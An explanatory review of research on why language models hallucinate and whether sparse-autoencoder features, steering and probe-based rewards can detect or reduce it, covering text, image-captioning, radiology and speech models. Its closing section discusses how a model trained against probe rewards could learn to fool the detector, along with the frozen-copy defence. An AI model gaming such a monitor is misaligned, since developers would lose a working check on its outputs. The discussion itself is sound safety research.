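Haiku continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A model learns from its original training text that a sport usually follows those words, so a guess is a reasonable continuation. When asked the same thing as a question in a chat, Haiku produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

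In the graph for the chat, features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a stronger pathway through a group of "can't answer" features pushed towards the apology. These features receive input from features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, also push towards refusal. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers become active and suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

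Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues explain the error as follows:

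1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, as it does in any chat.
2. Karpathy's name activates several of the known-entity and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's name does.
3. These features suppress the features for unfamiliar names and for "can't answer", even though the model cannot reliably name one of his papers.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model produces a plausible title. Karpathy is known for deep learning, and this is one of the best-known papers in deep learning.

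To test the explanation, the researchers strongly suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features. The "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually Haiku refused to answer. They also asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors. The known-answer features stayed inactive, and Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper of his. When the researchers turned those features up, it invented one.

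Other results fit this explanation less well. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions needed strengths far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. The Karpathy case shows that hallucinations can arise this way, but it doesn't show how many do.

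### Familiarity and accuracy

If recognising a name is enough to suppress a refusal, a model should make many mistakes about famous people. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured recognition and accuracy on the same names in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each type, and the prompt asked for one sentence about each name.

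Just before the model began to answer, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity in an MLP was:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. If a layer had four equally active neurons, the concentration would be 0.25, and if only one of them were active it would be 1. Brzezinka also tried a second measure of spread, entropy, and reported the better of the two. Neither requires labelled training examples. For athletes, the results were:

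| Model | AUROC, famous against invented names | Famous athletes described correctly five times out of five, strict grading | The same, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activations distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, although its answers about the famous ones nearly always got some detail wrong. The strict grader overstates the error rate because it also failed some answers cut off by a length limit, but accuracy rises with model size in the lenient count too. The measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at least as well (0.97 or higher), so the result can't be explained by invented names looking odd.

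Among the famous athletes, no measure consistently separated correct answers from wrong ones. A probe on the largest model reached 0.929, but only nine athletes in that comparison had wrong answers, and the same method did badly on other models. The familiarity signal had almost no effect on behaviour. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once. A model can therefore have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar without that signal triggering anything like Haiku's default refusal.

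*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. However, familiarity is not simply a preference for famous names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and measured each scientist's fame by page length, page views and external links. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for fame would produce.

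### Facts that become harder to retrieve

Fine-tuning can make a model hallucinate about things it used to get right. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on short factual questions and answers. In seven steps, they raised the share of training facts unknown to the original model from 0 to 100%. The models got more test questions wrong when the training contained more unknown facts and when it lasted longer. The models were not trained to abstain, so every wrong answer counted as a hallucination.

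MoRFI is a method for finding SAE features involved in this decline. It looks for features in the middle layer whose average strength rises or falls steadily over the seven steps. To exclude flukes, it repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and keeps only the features that rank among the 1,000 largest changes every time. Dimakopoulos and colleagues then took the models trained longest on unknown facts alone and steered them with one candidate feature at a time:

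| Model | Accuracy, trained on known facts | Accuracy, trained on unknown facts | With the best single feature steered | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 38% |

The average gain was almost as large on questions that were not used to choose the features or their strengths. Steering features with no trend mostly lowered accuracy. The model trained on known facts also got 72% to 87% of the recovered answers right. Steering cannot supply a fact that is missing from the weights, so at least some of the lost facts were still stored and had only become harder to retrieve.

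*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible reason. As the share of facts the model did not already know grew in the training data, both its accuracy and its attention to the key entities in the question fell. This resembles the loss of attention that Ferrando and colleagues produced by steering.

MoRFI identifies features that affect retrieval after a particular kind of training. It does not detect whether a given answer is wrong, and its results do not show that the features represent falsehood. In Llama, one of the best features fires on geographical regions and another on places, cities and countries, and most of the recovered facts are about countries and capitals. Turning the first feature up helped, and so did turning the second one down. The best steering strengths pushed the features well past their values in the model trained on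 known facts, so steering improved the answers without restoring the earlier internal state.

### Detecting a wrong answer

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a hallucination detector from SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. They first averaged the SAE features of factual examples at each layer and measured how far each example was from that average. The gap between hallucinated and factual examples was close to zero in the early layers and grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, but part of the growth may occur because activation vectors are longer in later layers.

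Within those layers, they scored each feature by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

C = s × d · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here s is the feature's strength and d its direction, and the two u vectors are the ones the model uses to score the wrong and the right answer as the next token. A high C means that the feature directly raises the wrong answer's score relative to the right one's. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 highest-ranked features and trained a probe on them, using 1,440 examples from HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and factual answers. They tested it on the remaining 360 examples and on 4,000 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that had played no part in training. The AUROC scores were:

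| Detector | What it uses | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 100 SAE features | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | Full activations | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning between repeated answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |

A set of 100 random features from the same layers scored only 0.76 and 0.68, so it matters which features are chosen. But HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope shrank from 8.5 points to 1.5 on the unfamiliar questions, which suggests that much of its advantage was specific to HaluEval. The paper also gives two different accuracies on HaluEval, 82.8% and 85.6%, for what seems to be the same detector.

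Chen and colleagues trained the probe on answers labelled as factual or hallucinated, but its individual features suggest that it detects specific recurring mistakes rather than falsehood in general. One feature fires when the model gives the year 1993 instead of the correct year, and another fires when the model confuses pairs such as Tesla and Edison. A detector that has learned a list of such mistakes can miss a new one.

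Ferrando and colleagues found a different kind of signal by comparing correct and incorrect answers from an earlier Gemma model, leaving out refusals. The most general feature, read just before the answer, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it fires on sentences about missing information, such as one saying that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", so it is better described as a feature for uncertainty than for falsehood.

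### Errors without doubt

A detector that looks for uncertainty will tend to miss errors made with confidence. Kim and colleagues tested seven such detectors. Their hallucination scores were highest, at 0.57 on average, for questions on which the model would admit uncertainty under some wording, and averaged 0.42 for both kinds of confident error. The detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained when the model was free to say "I don't know". Detectors that read internal activations did best on persistent errors, which is some evidence that activations contain information that the wording of an answer does not.

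A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it can produce the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then used differently worded prompts to draw out mistakes. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these mistakes. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a similar range, 10% to 40%, and found the pattern at many certainty thresholds. Such errors may still be detectable, because the right answer is in the model's weights and conflicts with the one it gives. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe specifically on these confident errors, and it beat general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%.

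A false belief produces no such conflict. Suppose the training data repeated a popular error about a famous person so often that the model learned it as a fact. When someone asks about that person, the name is familiar, so the known-entity features suppress any refusal. The attention heads retrieve the stored answer as usual. The answer has a high probability and stays the same when the question is reworded. All of this would look the same if the claim were true, because the model's weights do not contain the fact that makes it false.

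This argument follows from the mechanisms above, but none of these experiments tests it on its own. Kim and colleagues' method would group a learned falsehood with a fact the model never learned, because no rewording brings out the right answer in either case. A detector could therefore score well on that group by recognising gaps in knowledge while missing every false belief in it. Finding those false beliefs requires checking the answer against an outside source.

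## Can steering features reduce hallucination?

A steered model can avoid a false answer by giving the right one or by giving none, and a count of false answers alone doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. Without steering, it gets 600 right and 350 wrong, and declines to answer the other 50. Steering could halve the false answers in very different ways:

| Effect of steering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
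|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 350 | 50 | 63% |
| Model withholds half of its answers at random | 300 | 175 | 525 | 63% |
| Model withholds mostly wrong answers | 570 | 175 | 255 | 77% |
| Model replaces half of its wrong answers with right ones | 775 | 175 | 50 | 82% |

Withholding answers at random gives up 300 right answers to avoid 175 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.7 times (300/175) as much harm as a right answer does good. A model that withholds mostly wrong answers gives up only 30 right ones to avoid the same 175, so withholding is worthwhile if the ratio is above 0.17 (30/175).

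Turning up the unknown-entity feature makes a model decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues could also steer a model into refusing questions about entities it did know, so a drop in false answers means little without a count of the right answers lost. Similarly, a model writing descriptions can avoid mistakes by mentioning less.

### Describing images

The strongest results come from vision-language models, which turn a picture into extra tokens that a language model reads along with the text. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture. A metric called CHAIR measures this by comparing captions with a list of the objects in each photo:

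CHAIR_S = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

CHAIR_I = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

If one caption mentions a dog, a ball and a non-existent tree, and another mentions two real objects, CHAIR_S is 1/2 and CHAIR_I is 1/5. Neither score penalises a caption for leaving out real objects. A second test, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a dog in the image. For questions about absent objects, it picks the objects at random, from the most common objects or, in the hardest version, from objects that usually appear with the ones in the image.

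Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, had the model LLaVA-NeXT-8B caption photos and recorded its activations whenever it named an object. Using a ready-made SAE, they looked for the feature that fires more often on real objects than on imagined ones by the widest margin, and for the feature with the widest margin the other way. Their method, SSL, adds the "faithful" direction at the image tokens and subtracts the "hallucinatory" one at the tokens the model has already written. The strength depends on the length of each activation x:

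α = γ × ‖x‖ / ‖d‖

This makes the push the same fraction, γ, of every activation, so it is neither negligible at some tokens nor overwhelming at others.

Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, found their feature with 10,000 yes-or-no questions about objects. Half of the objects were in the picture, and the other half were absent ones that GPT-3.5 had suggested as likely to appear there. They picked the feature that fires more often on right answers than on wrong ones by the widest margin, and steered with that feature alone. The two methods changed the CHAIR scores as follows:

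| Method | Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6% → 25.2% | 8.0% → 6.5% |
| SSL | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% → 41.1% | 14.2% → 12.0% |
| SSL | InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4% → 38.5% | 13.1% → 11.5% |
| SAVE | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2% → 21.4% | 7.9% → 5.4% |
| SAVE | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2% → 28.0% | 9.0% → 7.0% |
| SAVE | Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0% → 20.2% | 7.2% → 5.9% |

Shorter captions do not explain the SSL results, because the average length barely changed in the two LLaVA models and rose from 92 to 103 in InstructBLIP.

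The most impressive result in the table, SAVE on Qwen2-VL, looks less reliable. The share of captions that mention an object absent from the image halved, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell by only 18%. If each faulty caption contained as many errors as before, the total number of errors also halved, and the model must have mentioned about 38% fewer objects. Alternatively, the faulty captions may have contained more errors each. The same calculation for the other five rows gives almost no change in the number of objects mentioned, so those improvements probably don't come from mentioning fewer objects.

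SAVE helped much less on POPE's yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose by 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points on the three versions, or about 11 more right answers out of 9,000. Qwen2-VL gained 1.8 points on the easiest version and lost 1.5 on the hardest. A model writing a caption can replace a doubtful object with one it sees clearly, but it can't do that when it has to answer yes or no about a particular object.

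Park and colleagues also checked that steering had not simply made LLaVA-NeXT say "no" more often. On average across the three versions, steering corrected 37 answers from "yes" to "no" and 41 from "no" to "yes".

The choice of feature mattered. In LLaVA-1.6, steering with the SAVE feature lowered CHAIR_S to 21.4%, while steering towards the feature most associated with wrong answers raised it to 38.0%. Steering away from that feature helped only a little (29.8%). Random features gave results between 21.4% and 38.0%. Steering with the best three features instead of the best one lost most of the benefit (30.2%).

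### Chest X-rays

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered three models that write radiology reports. They chose features by their effects instead of their labels. At each of four layers, they switched off about 500 features, one at a time, while the model wrote reports on 100 validation cases, and counted the errors. If switching off a feature reduced errors, it became a candidate to suppress, and if errors rose, it became a candidate to boost. With so many features and only 100 cases, some probably ranked highly by luck.

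Their main measure, GREEN, uses another language model to compare each report with a radiologist's:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Steering raised the average GREEN score in all three models. In the main one, RadVLM, it went from 27.7% to 28.8% on the test set from MIMIC-CXR, the collection the researchers had used to find the features. It went from 49.7% to 53.6% on a separate collection, IU-Xray. The error counts were less encouraging:

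| Error | MIMIC-CXR, 3,314 reports | IU-Xray, 3,307 reports |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | 2,140 → 2,363 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | 6,498 → 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | 203 → 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | 310 → 245 |
| All significant errors, including two rarer kinds | 15,379 → 16,014 | 9,565 → 8,852 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the GREEN score improved although the model made more errors. This can happen because recovering a missing finding raises the score more than inventing one lowers it. For example, a report with three matched findings and seven errors scores 3/10. If the model recovers one missing finding, the report has four matches and six errors, and scores 4/10. If the model then invents two findings, the errors rise to eight and the score falls to 4/12, which is still higher than 3/10.

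Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the steered reports are more complete, and that missing a collapsed lung is worse than adding a redundant remark. That tradeoff may suit some hospitals, but false findings are hallucinations, and steering increased them by 21% on one collection and 10% on the other. Not all of them were harmless. In one IU-Xray case, the unsteered model correctly described a normal study, while the steered one wrongly reported fluid around the lungs and partly collapsed lung tissue.

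Steering a feature often reduced one kind of error but increased another. At one layer, switching off any one of 80 features, out of 500, led to fewer false findings but more missing ones. None of the 500 features works as a "hallucination" control that a hospital could simply turn down.

### Speech recognition

OpenAI's Whisper turns speech into text, but it often produces fluent sentences from recordings that contain no speech. It learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio, where silence or music sometimes comes with unrelated text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) steered the encoder, which processes the sound before Whisper writes anything. They trained a classifier to predict hallucination from SAE features, took its 10 most important features and shifted each away from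 hallucination.

In Whisper large-v3, steering at two layers cut the hallucination rate on noise from 86.9% to 27.3%. An ordinary steering vector, calculated as a difference of means, lowered it only to 82.4%. The rate is the share of noise clips that get past Whisper's own filter, which uses the model's estimate that nobody is speaking and its confidence in the text.

Steering made transcription of real speech less accurate. The word error rate rose from 2.1% to 3.7% on clear English recordings and from 4.0% to 7.6% on harder ones. Steering only the last encoder layer achieved nearly the same hallucination rate (29.0%) with word error rates of 2.4% and 4.9%, so steering a second layer added errors for little benefit. Chinese transcription became almost useless, with the character error rate rising from 9.3% to 59.9% on one set of recordings and from 10.5% to 66.2% on another.

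Steering was only one of the causes. Aparin and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions without adding back the reconstruction error. This roughly doubled the Chinese error rates on average across layers, even when no feature was changed. They suggest that the SAE reconstructed Chinese speech badly because it had not been trained on it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the original activation and adding only the change caused by steering.

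*AudioSAE* (2026) steered Whisper with 100 features. False detections of speech fell from 37% to 11%, and English word errors rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%, but tripling the steering strength severely damaged transcription.

### Why having the source helps

When a model describes a picture, the information it needs is in its input, and it can attend to the picture again before each word. Park and colleagues found that steering increased attention to the image tokens and reduced attention to the text of the question. In one caption, after the words "In the distance, a", the unsteered model's probability for "boat" jumped in the second-to-last layer, although the picture contained no boat. The steered model favoured "mountain", which was in the picture.

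Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, looked at an earlier stage, the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5. Given a photo of a black apple, the model called the apple red because a strawberry feature was so active that it outweighed the apple features. Suppressing the strawberry feature or strengthening the apple features produced the answer "black", so the right information was already present.

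One steering direction can help with many pictures because "rely more on the image" is the same correction whatever the image shows. No single correction works for birthplaces, since a direction that changes the answer from Berlin to the right city for one player would be wrong for the next. Steering can sometimes make stored facts easier to retrieve, as in the MoRFI experiments, but it can't add facts the model hasn't stored.

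None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and they used different models and metrics for images, speech and text. Whisper also fits the explanation slightly differently, because the correct transcript of traffic noise is empty. Whisper is therefore learning to abstain, and the recording shows when it should.

### Answering from memory

Abdaljalil, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, use SAE features to help language models answer from memory, but they don't steer with them. They turn the features into advice in the prompt:

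1. Ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. If they vary little, keep the original question.
2. If they vary a lot, find SAE features that are active on the answers but not on the question.
3. Compare each feature's written description with the question. If some descriptions are unusually far from it, tell the model not to consider those topics. Otherwise, tell it to consider the closest ones.
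4. Ask again, and repeat up to three times if the answers still vary.

For example, Gemma 2 9B said that the station in London for Hogwarts in real life was King's Cross. After an instruction to disregard the Harry Potter franchise and details of film production, it said that no such station exists. Accuracy on 400 questions from each of three collections was:

| Model | Prompt | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | BioASQ (biology) | WikiDoc (medicine) |
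|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Question alone | 63.6% | 41.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | "Think carefully before answering" | 64.0% | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAFE | 65.4% | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question alone | 31.6% | 31.1% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SAFE | 41.0% | 34.2% | 43.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of 29.45% is relative, equal to 9.3 percentage points for Llama on TruthfulQA. Gemma's gains are two to seven questions per collection. Abdaljalil and colleagues tried the "think carefully" prompt only on Gemma, so nobody knows how much of Llama's larger gain it would have produced.

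SAFE also relies on consistency, and consistent answers can be wrong. When asked what enChIP is, Gemma first described a machine learning platform, and after SAFE's advice it described a technology based on microfluidic chips. Its answers had become more consistent, but both descriptions were wrong, because enChIP is a method for isolating a chosen piece of the genome together with the molecules bound to it.

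In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested steering on two small Gemma 3 models. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, so that abstaining could not improve the score. SAE features predicted whether an answer would be wrong with an average AUROC of 0.715. Many of the predictive features tracked something irrelevant, such as the letter of the right option or the layout of the prompt, so the researchers filtered those out before steering.

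The researchers then changed one feature at a time on the tokens of the question or of the answer options. In 41,280 interventions, they turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The carefully chosen features corrected 0.189% of the initially wrong answers, which was about three times the 0.058% for random features but still negligible.

Features chosen by the method of HalluSAE, the hallucination detector, changed the scores of the answer options much more, but in 3,650 interventions they corrected only 5 answers and spoiled 9. A feature can therefore predict errors well, and even strongly change the answer scores, without fixing the errors. Changing several features together might work better, and the next study tried this.

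### Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested the known-entity features in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The goal was calibration, meaning that the model should answer the questions it can get right and refuse the others.

Reading the features worked, with the strongest signal in the middle layers, as in Gemma. The best single SAE feature distinguished known from unknown entities across entity types with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898). A plain probe reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941) and a difference-of-means direction 0.859. The intervals for the feature and the probe overlap, and Vicentino treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. The SAE therefore made the signal easier to interpret but did not improve detection.

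Steering with a single feature had no effect on the model's refusals. Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of removing random sets of 200. This looked like progress because in earlier work with larger sets, removing random features had worked as well as removing the chosen ones.

A Claude model then graded the answers. The intervention had made the tested model confabulate about entities it was supposed to know. Wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, right answers fell from 8% to zero, and answers that were neither fell from 30% to 23%.

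The comparison with random features showed that these 200 features mattered, but not that removing them helped. Counting only refusals could have made the same intervention look like a success.

However, the model got an oddly low 8% of questions about "known" entities right before steering, so either the questions were very hard or the grader was very strict, and there were few right answers to lose. The result is strong evidence against this intervention and against judging steering by statistical significance alone, but it doesn't rule out calibrating a model by steering other features.

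### Comparison with other methods

The studies of captions and speech tested steering against other ways of reducing hallucination. The figures are CHAIR_S for captions and the hallucination rate on city noises for Whisper:

| Test | No intervention | SAE steering | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6% | 25.2% | 27.2%, beam search |
| SSL, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% | 41.1% | 44.0%, OPERA |
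| SAVE, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2% | 21.4% | 26.8%, VISTA |
| SAVE, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2% | 28.0% | 21.4%, Devils |
| Whisper large-v3 | 96.0% | 19.9% | 15.5%, fine-tuning |

Beam search and OPERA change how the model chooses its words, VISTA steers with vectors made separately for each image, and Devils adjusts attention heads. SSL's lead over beam search is not much larger than the variation between runs. Devils clearly beat SAVE on one model but clearly lost to it on another, where Devils scored 36.0% and scores of 30.0% or more are typical.

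The caption tests didn't compare steering with a plain instruction to mention only what is clearly visible. This gap is important because prompting easily beat SAE steering on AxBench. The image models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

On current evidence, run-time steering is most useful when the model has an image or recording to work from and retraining is impractical. In captioning, it removed 15% to 50% of the cases where the model mentioned an object that wasn't there, though the largest reductions may be partly due to captions listing fewer objects. Steering has not yet shown a comparable benefit in these tests when the model answers from memory, and SAFE's gains came through the prompt.

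Steering has the advantage of needing less compute than retraining. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues needed about 27 GPU-hours to prepare steering for RadVLM, compared with roughly 350 for reinforcement learning, although they describe their gains as moderate by comparison and do not propose steering as a replacement. When retraining is possible, it can give better results. The fine-tuned version of Whisper hallucinated less than the steered one and made fewer mistakes on English speech, with 2.2% of words wrong on clear recordings instead of 3.7%.

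## Does training on features reduce hallucination better than steering them?

Steering has to correct a model every time it runs. Training can use the same internal signals to change the model's weights, so that it makes fewer mistakes or learns to repair them. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used this approach to cut one model's hallucinations by 58% in long answers written from memory, where steering has achieved very little. They did not test steering on the same questions, and most of the reduction disappears if the probes that read these signals stop running alongside the trained model.

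### Turning probes into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check answers quickly. Checking a biography requires a person or a model with web search, which is too slow and expensive when training needs millions of scores. Prasad and colleagues therefore used an expensive judge to label a large set of examples once. They then trained probes to predict the judge's verdicts from the model's activations, and used those predictions as the reward.

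The researchers prompted Gemma 3 12B with questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, extracted about five million factual claims from the answers and checked each one twice. The researchers treated a claim as undecided if the two checks disagreed. Gemini found support for 65% of the claims and classified 23% as hallucinated.

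The method, called RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), works as follows:

1. Gemma writes an answer.
2. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends.
3. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is hallucinated, and the system flags it at 0.7 or above.
4. In a separate conversation, Gemma chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
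5. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions, each by estimating the probability that Gemini would accept the passage.
6. Training makes high-scoring passages more likely.

RLFR uses probes rather than an SAE, despite the paper's title. The probes are small attention networks that combine activations from many tokens. On held-out examples, the probe that flags hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.94, and the other three scored 0.88.

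In one answer, the trained model credits the baseball player Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, then adds "actually, let me check that" and gives the right number, seven. A retraction is easier to write because it only has to withdraw the right detail. To keep Gemma from retracting everything, the researchers made retractions worth less:

reward for a correction = c

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (r − λ)

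The probabilities from the probes are c and r, and the researchers kept both c and r − λ between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty λ grows when retractions exceed 40% of the total and shrinks when they fall below that share. The reward for maintaining a claim is zero. A copy of the original Gemma screens out passages that are unreadable or too vague.

### What it cost

Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, at 32,768 rewards per step and 3.5 cents per search. The probes produced the same number of rewards for $3,818 of computing time, about 90 times less. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web summary of the paper, gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for all 360 steps.

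These figures exclude the cost of labeling data for the probes. That required checking five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per search, with one search per request, the labeling would cost roughly $58,000. On that estimate, the first training run cost about a sixth as much as using Gemini throughout, and the ninetyfold saving applies only to later runs that reuse the probes.

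Cheaper training methods did worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections raised the share of hallucinations that Gemma fixed by only 2% to 4%. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's own written verdicts as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new LongFact++ prompts. They split the reduction into hallucinations that the model no longer writes even without help, those it avoids because it can see its earlier corrections in the answer, and those it writes but then repairs. All figures are percentages of the untrained model's hallucinations:

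| Set-up | Fewer without help | Fewer after seeing corrections | Repaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, probes running | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model, no probes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Trained model, probes running, corrections kept out of the answer | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, probes running, corrections in the answer | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| The same, choosing from 32 candidate corrections | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

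Training alone accounts for 10 of the 58 points, and running the probes on the untrained model gives 31. Combining the two gives more than their sum because the trained model writes much better corrections. With corrections in the answer, the untrained model properly fixed or retracted 21% of the hallucinations that the probes caught, compared with 56% for the trained model.

The 10% reduction is a side effect, since RLFR rewarded Gemma only for its corrections and retractions, not for a more accurate first draft. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so the reduction doesn't come from saying less. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2.

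An average answer from the untrained model contained 17.5 hallucinated claims. With the full system, the model still wrote 9.6, of which it repaired 3.1. It also wrongly withdrew or altered 0.9 true claims, which leaves

9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4

or 42% of the original number. A reader still sees the 3.1 repaired claims, each followed by its correction or retraction.

The model wrongly altered claims because training taught it that maintaining a claim earns no reward. When the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, the untrained model stood by it 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. In about 3% of answers, a bad retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model said it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and repeatedly retracted what it had just written.

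Gemini judged both the probes' training examples and the final test, so any systematic mistake by Gemini would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate.

### Why a reward can work where steering fails

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) is the closest test of steering with the same kind of signal. It trained probes to detect hallucinations in seven models, then steered each model along the direction its probe had learned. The steering corrected none of the hallucinations. In models with more than 410 million parameters, a simple measure of the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than the probes did, but the probes could be used before the model had written anything.

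Steering along a single direction can't supply the missing fact, because that fact differs for each question. But training can teach the model to respond to a warning by withdrawing the claim, which is suitable whatever the claim is about.

The model's activations seem to contain information that it doesn't use when judging its own corrections. When the researchers drew 256 candidate corrections from the untrained model and used the probes to choose among them, 34% of the caught hallucinations were properly handled, compared with 22% when Gemma chose by rating the candidates in writing. Goodfire suggests that a model might not use this information by itself because it is unsure whether the user wants facts or fiction, because earlier training rewarded confident answers, or because the internal check is poorly connected to the part of the model that produces the claim.

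Even so, 31 of the 58 points required no change to the model's weights or activations. They came from flagging a claim, asking the model about it and putting the response into the text, much as SAFE put its advice into the prompt. When a model answers from memory and the developer can't retrain it, this looks more promising than steering.

### Could the model learn to fool the probes?

A model trained with rewards from a detector can raise its score by hallucinating less or by making its hallucinations harder to detect. In the second case, the hallucinations continue and the developer no longer has a working detector.

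Goodfire makes the probes harder to game by running them on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model writes a correction, the copy processes that text, and the probes read the copy's activations to compute the reward. Training never changes the copy, so the trained model can affect the reward only through the words it writes, not by changing its own activations. It could still learn wording that gets a bad correction a high reward.

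The results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. With corrections kept out of the answer, the share of caught hallucinations that the model properly fixed or retracted rose from 17% to 52% during training. Gemini judged the corrections and retractions using web search, so the improvement was not just a higher probe score.

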